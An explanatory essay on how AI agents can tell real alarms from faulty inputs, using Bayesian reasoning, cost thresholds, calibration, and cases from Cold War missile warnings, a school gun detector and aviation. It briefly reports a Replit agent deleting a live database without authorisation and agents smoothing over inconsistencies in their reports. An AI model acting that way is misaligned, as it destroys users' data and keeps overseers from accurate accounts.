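# When an AI agent should suspect its own inputs are faulty

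## How to tell a real alarm from a faulty source

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. In its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, the legal site Inside Privacy describes agents as systems that "can plan, reason, and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks". People have less control over an agent than over a chatbot whose answers they read before using. For that reason, DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, warns in its account of the same report that unreliability can become a major problem.

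An agent relies entirely on its inputs, which include its prompt, tool results, sensor readings, retrieved documents and its own earlier notes. Most inputs are right, and an agent that doubted all of them would get nothing done. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, allows a model to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault. Alarming inputs that might be wrong are harder to handle. If a database query returns zero customers, somebody may have deleted the records, or the query may have gone to the wrong place. An agent that responds to a deletion that never happened has acted on a false alarm, and one that ignores a real deletion has made a miss. Making an agent more sceptical reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the two errors have to be considered together.

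### Loud and quiet faults

Some faults are easy to recognise because they produce an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, calls these loud. Examples are a timeout, a tool that is no longer available, and a call that the tool rejects because a parameter was renamed. A quiet fault returns a well-formed value that is wrong or incomplete. In Kraishan's tests, this was a number shifted by 20 to 60 percent, a list missing one element, or a field with the wrong content. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses faults from real software, which fall into the same two groups. A permission error or a locked database produces a message, but a truncated query result can look complete.

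Faults that produce no error message are common in ordinary services. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but slightly mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs (interfaces that programs use to request data from a service). Eleven returned a success code with a wrong or incomplete result for at least one request. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the count for the unfiltered collection, which in one case was 691 times too large.

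Agents notice quiet faults, such as a wrong number, much less often than loud ones, such as an error message. An agent only has to read an error message, but to catch a wrong number it needs an expectation to compare it with. For example, an agent that knows the size of a fuel tank can tell that a gauge is wrong when it shows more fuel than the tank can hold. Zero is especially hard to judge because it is a legitimate answer to "how many rows?" and also what many broken queries return.

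### Two explanations for an empty database

Suppose an agent that looks after a company's customer database runs a routine count and gets zero. The data may have been wiped, or a faulty source may have returned a false zero. For illustration, suppose that a real wipe has happened in 1 check out of 10,000, that the count is always zero after a wipe, and that a faulty connection gives a false zero in 1 check out of 200.

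These frequencies are base rates, meaning how often a thing occurs before anyone takes the present signal into account. Bayes' rule combines them with the signal:

$$P(\text{wipe} \mid \text{zero}) = \frac{P(\text{zero} \mid \text{wipe})\,P(\text{wipe})}{P(\text{zero} \mid \text{wipe})\,P(\text{wipe}) + P(\text{zero} \mid \text{no wipe})\,P(\text{no wipe})}$$

The probability that a zero reflects a real wipe is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.005 × 0.9999), or about 2%. In a million checks, the agent would see about 5,100 zeros, of which about 100 would come from real wipes and the rest would be false.

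How often the signal appears when nothing has happened is different from how likely it is that nothing has happened, given the signal. This zero is therefore not necessarily 99.5% likely to be genuine, even though the check goes wrong only once in 200 times. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, describes the medical version, in which physicians confuse how often a test is positive in people with a disease with how likely the disease is after a positive test. In cybersecurity, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returns to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 argument that intrusion-detection software needs a very low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate, and finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low.

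When faults are rare, most suspicions of a fault can also be wrong. In tests by Dip and colleagues, a model acting as judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of the clean ones. If only 1 result in 200 were faulty, about 97% of that judge's flags would be on good results.

So the agent takes a second reading. Before any reading, the odds of a wipe are 1 to 9,999. A reading of zero is 200 times as likely after a wipe as without one, so each independent zero multiplies the odds by 200. The first zero raises them to about 1 to 50, and a second raises them to about 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

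An independent check uses a second source that would not fail for the same reason as the first, such as a count from a replica of the database that the agent reaches over a different network with different credentials. If the agent repeats its query through the same broken connection, it will get zero whether or not the customers are there. The repeated query therefore multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays near 2%. When a single failure makes several sources wrong together, which is called a common-cause fault, their agreement proves little.

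Real sources usually fall in between. The deciding factor is the chance that the second source gives a false zero when the first has.

| What the agent has seen | Chance that the second source shares the fault | Probability of a real wipe |
|---|---|---|
| One zero | – | 2% |
| A second zero, same broken connection | certain | 2% |
| A second zero, partly shared equipment | 1 in 10 | 17% |
| A second zero, independent source | 1 in 200 | 80% |

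In the third row, even a 10% chance of shared failure removes most of the value of the second reading.

Repeating the query can sometimes help. If the repeat returns the usual number of rows, the agent can rule out the wipe with almost no extra work, and Dip and colleagues found that blind retries work well for faults that clear within a call or two. But the agent learns little from a repeated zero. In most of their tests, the fault recurred on every call, and retrying returned the same wrong number.

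When only one service is available, a differently built query can sometimes replace a second source. The method of Dip and colleagues relies on the fact that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that fail it must equal the total without the condition. Suppose a catalogue has 120 liver samples and an agent wants the human ones. The service ignores the word "human" and returns 120. When the agent asks for liver samples that are not human, the service ignores the condition again and returns 120. The two counts add up to 240, but the service gives the total as 120, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong. The check would miss a fault that distorted all the counts in proportion.

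### When the evidence is good enough to act

A probability does not settle what to do. That depends on the costs of the two errors. Call the cost of acting on a false alarm $C_f$ and the cost of a miss $C_m$, and let $p$ be the probability that the event is real. If the agent acts, it expects to lose $(1-p)\,C_f$. If it does nothing, it expects to lose $p\,C_m$. Acting is better when

$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

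Doctors use a rule of the same form to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, where $C_f$ is the harm of treating a patient who doesn't need it and $C_m$ is the benefit of treating one who does.

Restoring the database from last night's backup erases whatever customers entered today. Suppose that doing so when there was no wipe causes 50 units of harm, and that leaving a real wipe alone causes 150. The agent should then restore only if the probability of a real wipe is above 50/200, or 25%. After one zero reading, that probability is 2%, so restoring would cause 49 units of harm on average and waiting only 3, and the agent should not restore. After a second, independent zero reading, the probability is 80%, so restoring would cause 10 units on average and waiting 120, and the agent should restore.

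If a needless page to an engineer does 1 unit of harm and a miss still does 150, the threshold for paging is 1/151, or about 0.7%. A single zero already puts the probability of a real alarm at 2%, so the agent should page after the first reading and restore only after the second. It doesn't have to decide whether it believes the alarm, because each action has its own threshold. At 2%, a minor, reversible action can be right while a more disruptive one is wrong. When the readings come from partly shared equipment, two zeros reach the 25% needed for a restore only if the chance of a shared fault is below about 6%.

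Checking again also has a downside, which can be included in the same calculation. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability of disease. A physician should withhold treatment without testing below the lower cut-off, treat without testing above the upper one, and test in between, where the test is worth its risks. In the database example, if an independent check counts as a loss of 1, the range where checking is worthwhile runs from about 0.8% to 98%. So even at 80%, a third independent source would be worth consulting before the restore, if one were available for that loss. The advice to restore after two zeros assumes that no such source is available, or that the delay would do more damage than the check could prevent.

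### Act, check, escalate, or override in silence

An agent with an alarming input has four broad responses. The first is to treat the event as real and intervene. If the alarm is false, intervening can cause damage, which is worst when nobody can undo it. Fortune reported in July 2025 that a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The agent's later explanation was that it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without authorisation. This is close to the example above, with the worst outcome, but the evidence is thin. The Stack noted that the user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and a language model's explanation of its earlier conduct can be plausible but may not match the actual cause.

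An agent can check whether an alarm is real by seeking more evidence before it does anything irreversible. Checking takes time, which matters if data are disappearing meanwhile. A worse danger is that the check shares the original fault and makes the agent more confident for no good reason. Asking a second copy of the same model carries this risk, since both copies have the same training and will tend to misjudge the same things.

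Escalation means passing the signal, together with one's doubts about it, to a person or system with the authority to decide. An engineer who reads "the customer table is empty" will rush to the backup, while one who reads "one count returned zero, which is more often a connection fault than a wipe" will check the connection. Anthropic prefers that Claude respond in ways like this, by raising concerns, seeking clarification or declining to proceed, rather than take drastic action on its own authority. Escalation only works if someone is available and paying attention. In the example, 49 of every 50 pages are false, and an engineer who learns this may stop answering. The harm from a needless page is then well above 1, because each one makes a later miss more likely. If the harm were 4, the threshold for paging would be 2.6%, and a single zero would no longer justify a page.

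In a silent override, the agent discards or corrects the input on its own judgement and tells nobody. This is easy to mistake for competence because the agent will often be right. If 2% of zeros are real, an agent that ignores every zero is right 98% of the time. But even when the agent is right, the broken connection stays broken and misleads the next reader. If the agent is wrong, no one else knows there was anything to question. Kraishan observed a mild form in which some agents met a value that did not fit and smoothed over the inconsistency in their report to the user. Setting an input aside is often the correct decision, and saying so in the report is usually enough to remove the danger.

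### Calibration and the Brier score

All of this requires the agent's probabilities to be calibrated, which means its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns a 2% chance that each of a set of alarms is real, about one in fifty of them should be.

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many cases. The outcome counts as 1 if the event was real and 0 if it wasn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 the worst possible. For an alarm that proves false:

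- An agent that gave it 2% scores (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004.
- An agent that gave it 90% scores (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they thought. His original version adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. A forecaster with no skill at telling the days apart does best by stating the base rate every time. In Brier's example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so stating 30% every time would score 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

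The Brier score can hide missed alarms when real ones are rare. Suppose one of 50 alarms is real. An agent that gives every alarm a 2% probability of being real averages 0.0196, and an agent that gives every alarm 0% averages 0.0200, which is almost the same. But the first agent pages the engineer every time, and the second never does. With the losses used above, the second agent loses about 3 per alarm, three times as much as the first. The Brier score doesn't account for the harm a miss causes, so anyone testing an agent on rare emergencies has to count misses separately.

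Using tools can disturb an agent's calibration. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how confident a small language model was, with and without tools, on questions that every version got wrong. On a set of factual questions, average confidence rose from 88% without tools to 95% in a version trained to search the web. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 97% to 87% in a version trained to run code. The researchers attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Search results are noisy and nearly always include something that looks like support, whereas code returns a definite result that can expose an error. The model had only 3 billion parameters, so the shifts may differ in size in frontier models, but any agent that treats finding a document as confirmation would have the same problem.

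### Why an agent seldom knows the base rates

The arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on problems that stated the base rate and the accuracy of a test. With a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the right answer is 8.3%, and the models came very close on problems of this kind. Small models still made large errors when similar figures were part of a story. In a pilot with only four such problems per condition, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average and Qwen3-8B by 30. But an agent at work is rarely given the figures it would need, such as how often its connection returns a false zero.

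The answer is sensitive to the rate of false zeros, which no one has measured. If they occur in 1 check out of 50 instead of 1 in 200, both decisions reverse. One zero then means a 0.5% chance of a wipe, which is too low even to page someone, and two independent zeros mean a 20% chance, which is too low to justify a restore.

This ignorance is partly due to how little of the situation an agent sees. Anthropic says that Claude often lacks the wider context, may not know of an innocent explanation or whether others are already dealing with the matter, cannot always verify a claim or consult a colleague, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke a harmful intervention. An engineer who has worked with the database for two years remembers that the count fails whenever the backup job runs late, but an agent may have first seen the database four minutes ago and not know this.

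A model's general knowledge also ends at its training date. It may know roughly how often a popular database program malfunctioned before then, but nothing about the version released since or about a provider that began dropping connections this month. The alarm itself doesn't show that the old estimate is out of date.

Tests can also distort an agent's estimate of how likely an emergency or a fault is. Testing how an agent handles either one requires staging it, and staging many is the most efficient way to get a usable result. Kraishan planned a fault in four out of every five trials, which is sound experimental design but far more than an agent would meet in normal work. An agent trained on similar scenarios could carry their frequencies into its work. If real wipes occurred in 1 out of 10 training scenarios and the agent kept that base rate, it would judge a single zero 96% likely to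 be a real wipe and restore at once. If instead half its scenarios contained a false zero, it would put the chance of a wipe at 0.02% and not even page anyone. A model can also start treating everything as staged, as in the 2026 incidents in which models mistook the real internet for a simulation.

An operator can supply some of the missing numbers. For example, the operator can check the log and state in the prompt that five of the last thousand checks returned false zeros. The rate of real wipes is harder to get. At one check a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one wipe every 27 years, so no single company's log will contain enough wipes to estimate it.

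## False alarms that reached people: missile warnings, a school gun alert, an intelligence report

Cold War missile-warning crews had a few minutes to decide whether an alarm meant an attack or a fault in their equipment. Three false alarms, two American and one Soviet, are documented well enough to show how the people on duty decided. In two newer cases, AI systems produced wrong results that reached armed people. One system was a gun detector at a school, and the other was a chatbot that an intelligence analyst used.

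### How the American system checked itself

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, relied on satellites that detected the heat of a burning rocket motor and ground radars that tracked the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) called this pairing a critical design feature, because something that looks like a rocket motor in infrared will seldom also look like a missile on radar.

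NORAD's computers analysed the readings and sent the results to three other command posts. One belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and another was in the Pentagon. These posts also received data on submarine-launched missiles directly from the satellites and some of the radars, so their officers could compare NORAD's results with that data.

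When something looked suspicious, duty officers held a conference call. If they could not dismiss the threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders and started measures to protect forces. The next step, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine calls and 147 about possible threats to North America. Four led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. The causes were a rocket body falling out of orbit, test data in the live system, a Soviet training launch on an unusual path, and a failed chip.

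So the crews had plenty of practice with misleading sensor readings. False messages from the computers themselves were rarer, perhaps two or three a year by NORAD's estimate, and nobody kept records of them before June 1980. Like the agent with the empty database, the crews therefore had no base rate for this kind of fault.

### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. All of them were displaying output from NORAD's computers, so a single fault produced the same warning at each centre. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the pattern matched an all-out strike and that its appearance at several centres made a local glitch seem unlikely.

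Satellites and radars provided an independent check on NORAD's display, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown described in a memo to President Carter, which Odom (1979) passed on under the title *NORAD False Alarm*. Within sixty seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed signs that did not fit an attack. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200. A deputy director at the Pentagon command centre called a threat assessment conference, and by Brown's account its participants judged the attack false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes for NORAD's assessment.

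According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had already taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter in a memo that no nuclear forces had increased their alert. The memo is the better evidence because it was written within two weeks of the event.

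Test software that simulated an attack had somehow passed into the live display. Early press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape, but after months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's audit office, records that the Air Force then spent $16 million on a separate test facility.

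Test data entered the live system twice more in March 1980, but no forces reacted either time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes the precautions for the second test. Organisers had told every user 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD and opened a voice line between the centres. When a switch in Australia went to the wrong position and simulated data went out as real, everyone knew at once what had happened, because the advance notice had already made a fault the more likely explanation for any alarm.

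### June 1980: a faulty chip and a conference nobody needed

NORAD constantly sent its command posts a message to show that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some zeros with twos. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its officers could see no sign of an attack while Strategic Air Command's displays showed one.

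On 28 May 1980, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for about six seconds, and another command post's showed 9,000. The posts did not call a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. A longer false alarm followed on 3 June. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs that alarm from declassified records, whose times differ by about a minute in places.

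| Time on 3 June (Washington) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:31 | SAC's screen, which had cleared, shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
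| 02:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a display conference |
| 02:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 02:54 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 02:57 | The conference ends, and SAC stands down a minute later |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The fault affected each outgoing line separately, so comparing two screens was enough to expose it. That comparison would not have exposed the previous November's fault, which was upstream and made all the screens agree.

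The staff recognized early that the alarm was false but still took about half an hour to close the incident. Hart and Goldwater explain the threat assessment conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically triggered other actions, and a command aircraft took off after NORAD had already called the attack false. Podvig finds the official explanation too generous and asks why the officers could not have closed the matter sooner at a lower level. He suspects their checklists had no entry for a display they did not trust.

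SAC's order to start engines is easier to defend. The crews could switch the engines off again, and bombers on the ground would have had very little time to escape a real attack. Starting engines therefore had a low threshold, like paging an engineer in the database example. The case for SAC's response was weaker on 6 June, when the error returned while NORAD was running its equipment in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. SAC sent its crews out again. NORAD formally reported no attack after three and a half minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that the information was almost identical to that of 3 June.

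Reviewers disagreed about how serious the false messages had been. GAO wrote that they had "nearly caused an international crisis". Hart and Goldwater thought the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at each step. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan replied that the same faults could have had worse consequences if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

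The senators also worried about the opposite error, and asked whether crews busy tracing stray data could have recognised a real attack that followed it. An enemy might introduce the stray data on purpose. A record of correctly dismissing false alarms does not show that a crew would recognise a real attack, just as it would not show that the agent that ignores every zero could recognise a real one. After the 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that the "complacency" about handling false alerts disturbed him.

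### September 1983: Petrov's five missiles

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a secret Soviet command centre near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, a siren sounded and a panel lit up with "LAUNCH". Korducki (2025) writes in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* that the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The system went on to report five missiles in total, and the panel changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

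Petrov decided in under five minutes that the alarm was false. RFE/RL reports that he reached this conclusion because five missiles seemed an odd way to start a nuclear war, he did not fully trust the newly installed system, and ground radar was not confirming the launches. Each reason bears on whether an attack or a fault was more likely to produce what he saw.

Suppose, for illustration, that before anyone counted the missiles, an alarm from this system was 100 times as likely to be a fault as an attack. This figure takes into account that the system was new, since unproven systems break more often. Suppose also that only 1 real first strike in 100 would begin with about five missiles, because an attacker would want to destroy the other side's weapons before they could be used, and that half of all faults would show so few. The count is then 50 times as likely under a fault, which raises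 the odds in favour of a fault to 5,000 to 1. The five reports don't count as five pieces of evidence for an attack, because they came through the same satellite system. The computer's reliability rating also adds little, because Petrov had reason to doubt the rating too.

The radar evidence was weaker than it sounds, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. In the American system, satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a land-based missile and the main radars about 15, so radar lagged by at least ten minutes. If the Soviet lag was similar, the radars would have shown nothing five minutes into a real attack either. The lack of radar detections became strong evidence of a fault only later. By the time radar would have detected 95% of real attacks, still detecting nothing would have multiplied the odds of a fault by 20.

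The argument therefore depends mostly on the number of missiles, and it could have failed. Soviet leaders feared a strike on the political leadership and command centres, which might have opened with only a few missiles. If half of all real attacks began that way, the count would not have helped Petrov distinguish an attack from a false alarm. The odds would have stayed at 100 to 1 against an attack, and a 1% chance of nuclear attack is far too high to ignore. An accidental or unauthorised launch could also have involved five missiles.

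Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed too few missiles for a real attack. That reasoning would have failed if the fault had been like NORAD's in 1979, when a test scenario imitating a full-scale attack appeared on its screens. Hundreds of missiles on the display would have given Petrov a reason to believe the alarm, and only other sensors could have shown that it was false. Any agent that judges an input by whether a real event would look like that has the same limit. It can catch unrealistic faults, but it will miss those that resemble real events, as test data usually do.

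So luck played a part, both in the size of the error and in who was on duty. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes Petrov as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the warning system's programs. The military had put the system into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and Petrov knew its weaknesses better than an ordinary duty officer would have. Even so, he presented his decision as a feeling rather than a calculation. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he said in an interview reprinted in Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*.

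#### Did he report it or keep quiet?

Popular accounts disagree on what Petrov did next. RFE/RL writes that he had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command but didn't. NTI also writes, in *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, that he decided not to report it to his superiors. Korducki, whose account draws on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, writes that Petrov telephoned his commanders and reported a false alarm.

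The second version is better supported. An alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, as Peace Magazine also reports, so Petrov could not have suppressed it by staying silent. He did not endorse it, however. The two versions are compatible if "did not report it" means that he did not report an attack. By the definitions used here, Petrov escalated the alarm, because people with more authority received both the alarm and his reasons for doubting it. If he had silently overridden it, they would have had a machine's warning of an attack and no assessment from the person best placed to give one.

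Petrov's commanders could also have overruled him. Podvig told Korducki that Petrov was several layers below anyone who could order a launch, and that Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before firing. On this account, Petrov did not save the world single-handedly. Podvig still thinks Petrov's decision took courage, because he worked in a rigid hierarchy whose members were proud of their computers.

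### October 2025: a bag of crisps

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old student was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating crisps. Omnilert's AI system, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged the crumpled bag as a possible weapon and sent an alert.

Staff in the school district's security department looked at the images, saw no gun and cancelled the alert. But the principal missed the cancellation and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, in about eight cars by the student's count. They made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him before finding the bag.

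Omnilert acknowledged a false positive but said that the process had "functioned as intended". That is a fair description of the detector and the reviewers, because any detector sensitive enough to be useful will sometimes flag a harmless object, and the district had people check its alerts for that reason. But the process as a whole did not function as intended. The alarm passed from the software to the principal, then to the school's officer, then to the precinct, and each handoff left out some of its history. By the time armed officers set out, they were responding to a report of a person with a weapon, and they had no way to tell that it had begun as a software match that a human had already rejected.

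### September 2026: a chatbot and a ship's cargo

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that US forces in the Middle East had nearly boarded a Chinese ship earlier in the year because of a false intelligence report. CNN's four anonymous sources said the report described the cargo as nuclear weapons components (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war". Officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the material.

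The sourcing is thin. US Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going. Articles in the shipping press, such as Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), repeat CNN's story, so they do not independently confirm it.

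*The gate that was never there* (Churchill, 2026), a software company's newsletter that summarises CNN's report, gives more detail. In this account, aircraft were already in the air and a boarding party was ready when officials realised that the intelligence report was AI-generated. The chatbot had combined public information with secret signals intelligence and drawn the wrong conclusion about the cargo. If so, the intelligence report may have looked better supported than it was. Readers tend to count two kinds of intelligence as two sources, but the claim that both pointed to nuclear components came from one chatbot.

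Somebody evidently did check the report in time, so Churchill goes too far in concluding that it went unchecked before it became a plan. But the people planning the operation apparently learned very late that a chatbot had produced the key claim, and they should have been told from the start.

### What an escalation message should contain

An alarm passes through several people, each of whom knows only what the message contains. These cases suggest that the message should include four things.

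The message should name its source precisely enough for the reader to judge what else depends on that source. "SAC's screen shows 200 missiles" meant little until someone added that the figure came from NORAD's processed feed and not from the sensors. After June 1980, SAC's duty officers were told to compare the feed with the sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. For the ship, an equivalent note would have stated that a chatbot had identified the cargo and no analyst had confirmed it.

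A confidence rating should make clear whose confidence it expresses. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the US West Coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, according to Odom's White House memo *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). The radar had detected a falling rocket body. An instrument's rating describes how well a reading matches a pattern, and the person or agent who passes it on may know other reasons for doubt. In the March 1980 test incidents, NORAD sent both an assessment of confidence in the system and its own assessment. An AI agent could do the same by reporting a detector's score next to its own estimate of how likely the event is to be real.

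The message should also list what the sender has checked and what it is still too early to check. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, described a night when Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive follows Gates in dating this to November 1979, while Kimball places it on 3 June 1980, which fits the hour and the number of missiles well. On either date, Brzezinski needed to hear in the first call that the other systems showed no launches. If it was too early for them to detect any, he needed to know that too, so that he wouldn't be falsely reassured.

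Finally, a correction has to reach everyone who received the alarm, including people the original sender never contacted. At Kenwood, the cancellation needed to follow the alert from the principal to the police. One way to do this is to give each alarm a reference number and a place to look up its current status, and require people to check it before they act on the alarm. Whoever sends a correction should also ask recipients to acknowledge it, because an unread cancellation doesn't stop anyone from acting on the alarm. People also need a way to close an alarm at the level where it started. On 3 June 1980 the duty officer had to raise the alert in order to end it, and an aircraft took off as a result.

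The agent with the empty customer table could report all this in a few lines. It could say that a row count through the reporting connection returned zero at 14:05, that the likely cause is a connection fault, and that it puts the chance of a real wipe at about 2%. It could add that it has changed nothing and has not yet queried the replica, but will post the result under the same incident number by 14:10. If an engineer forwards the message, the colleague will also see how uncertain the alarm is.

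## Aircraft computers that received false sensor readings

The missile-warning crews had a few minutes to question an alarm, but an airliner's computers act on some sensor readings within a fraction of a second. Engineers must therefore decide years in advance how the aircraft will treat a reading that looks wrong. It can filter the reading out, trust it, put it to a vote among several sensors, or hand control to the pilots, and each of these approaches has ended in at least one accident.

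Most of the accidents involve the angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane on the side of the fuselage that turns with the airflow and measures how steeply the air meets the aircraft. If the angle grows too large, air stops flowing smoothly over the wings, they lose lift, and the aircraft stalls. Lowering the nose corrects this, and some aircraft do it automatically when the reading is too high, which is dangerous if the reading is false.

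### Qantas 72: a filter with a gap

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units, which process sensor readings and pass them to other systems, began sending brief false values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, concluded that the unit was probably attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another. The fault was hard to detect because the unit marked the false angle-of-attack values as valid.

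For most measurements, the flight computers used the median of the three units' values, so that one wild value had no effect. Angle of attack was an exception. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft slipped sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could go wrong together and outvote sensor 1 when it was nearest the truth. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and protected it with a filter:

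1. If sensor 1 or 2 strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the stray reading lasted longer than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
3. When the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without first comparing it with the third sensor.

The filter could handle single spikes, slow drifts and permanent jumps. It failed only if a short spike started the 1.2-second hold and another spike was present when the hold ended. This happened two minutes after the fault began. Sensor 2 gave 2.3 degrees, the faulty unit gave 50.6, and the computers used the average, about 26.

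The aircraft's computers pushed the nose down, and for nearly two seconds the captain's stick had no effect. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers were seated with their belts undone. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

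Averaging reduced an extreme reading of 50.6 degrees to a more believable 26, which left both of the computers' automatic nose-down corrections active. Above 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a mode that lacked one of these corrections, so a more extreme value would have done less harm.

The captain already distrusted the instruments because warnings of flying too slowly and too fast kept appearing, and the speed and altitude on the captain's display were jumping about. The first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain flew by those. These independent readings protected the captain's own flying, but the flight computers continued to use the faulty unit. The crew could have prevented the pitch-down only by switching off the unit's air data, and they received no message to do so. The fault message they received was about the unit's motion data,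 which the unit had correctly marked as invalid.

The unit involved in the 2008 accident had also produced data spikes for half an hour on a flight in 2006, without affecting the flight path. That crew switched it off, engineers tested it and found nothing wrong, and it returned to service. The ATSB considered this reasonable because minor equipment faults are common, but it criticised record-keeping that made a single unit's history hard to trace. The 2008 accident was the only known case of its kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340, which was rare enough to satisfy the certification rules.

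### Boeing 737 MAX: one sensor and repeated commands

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

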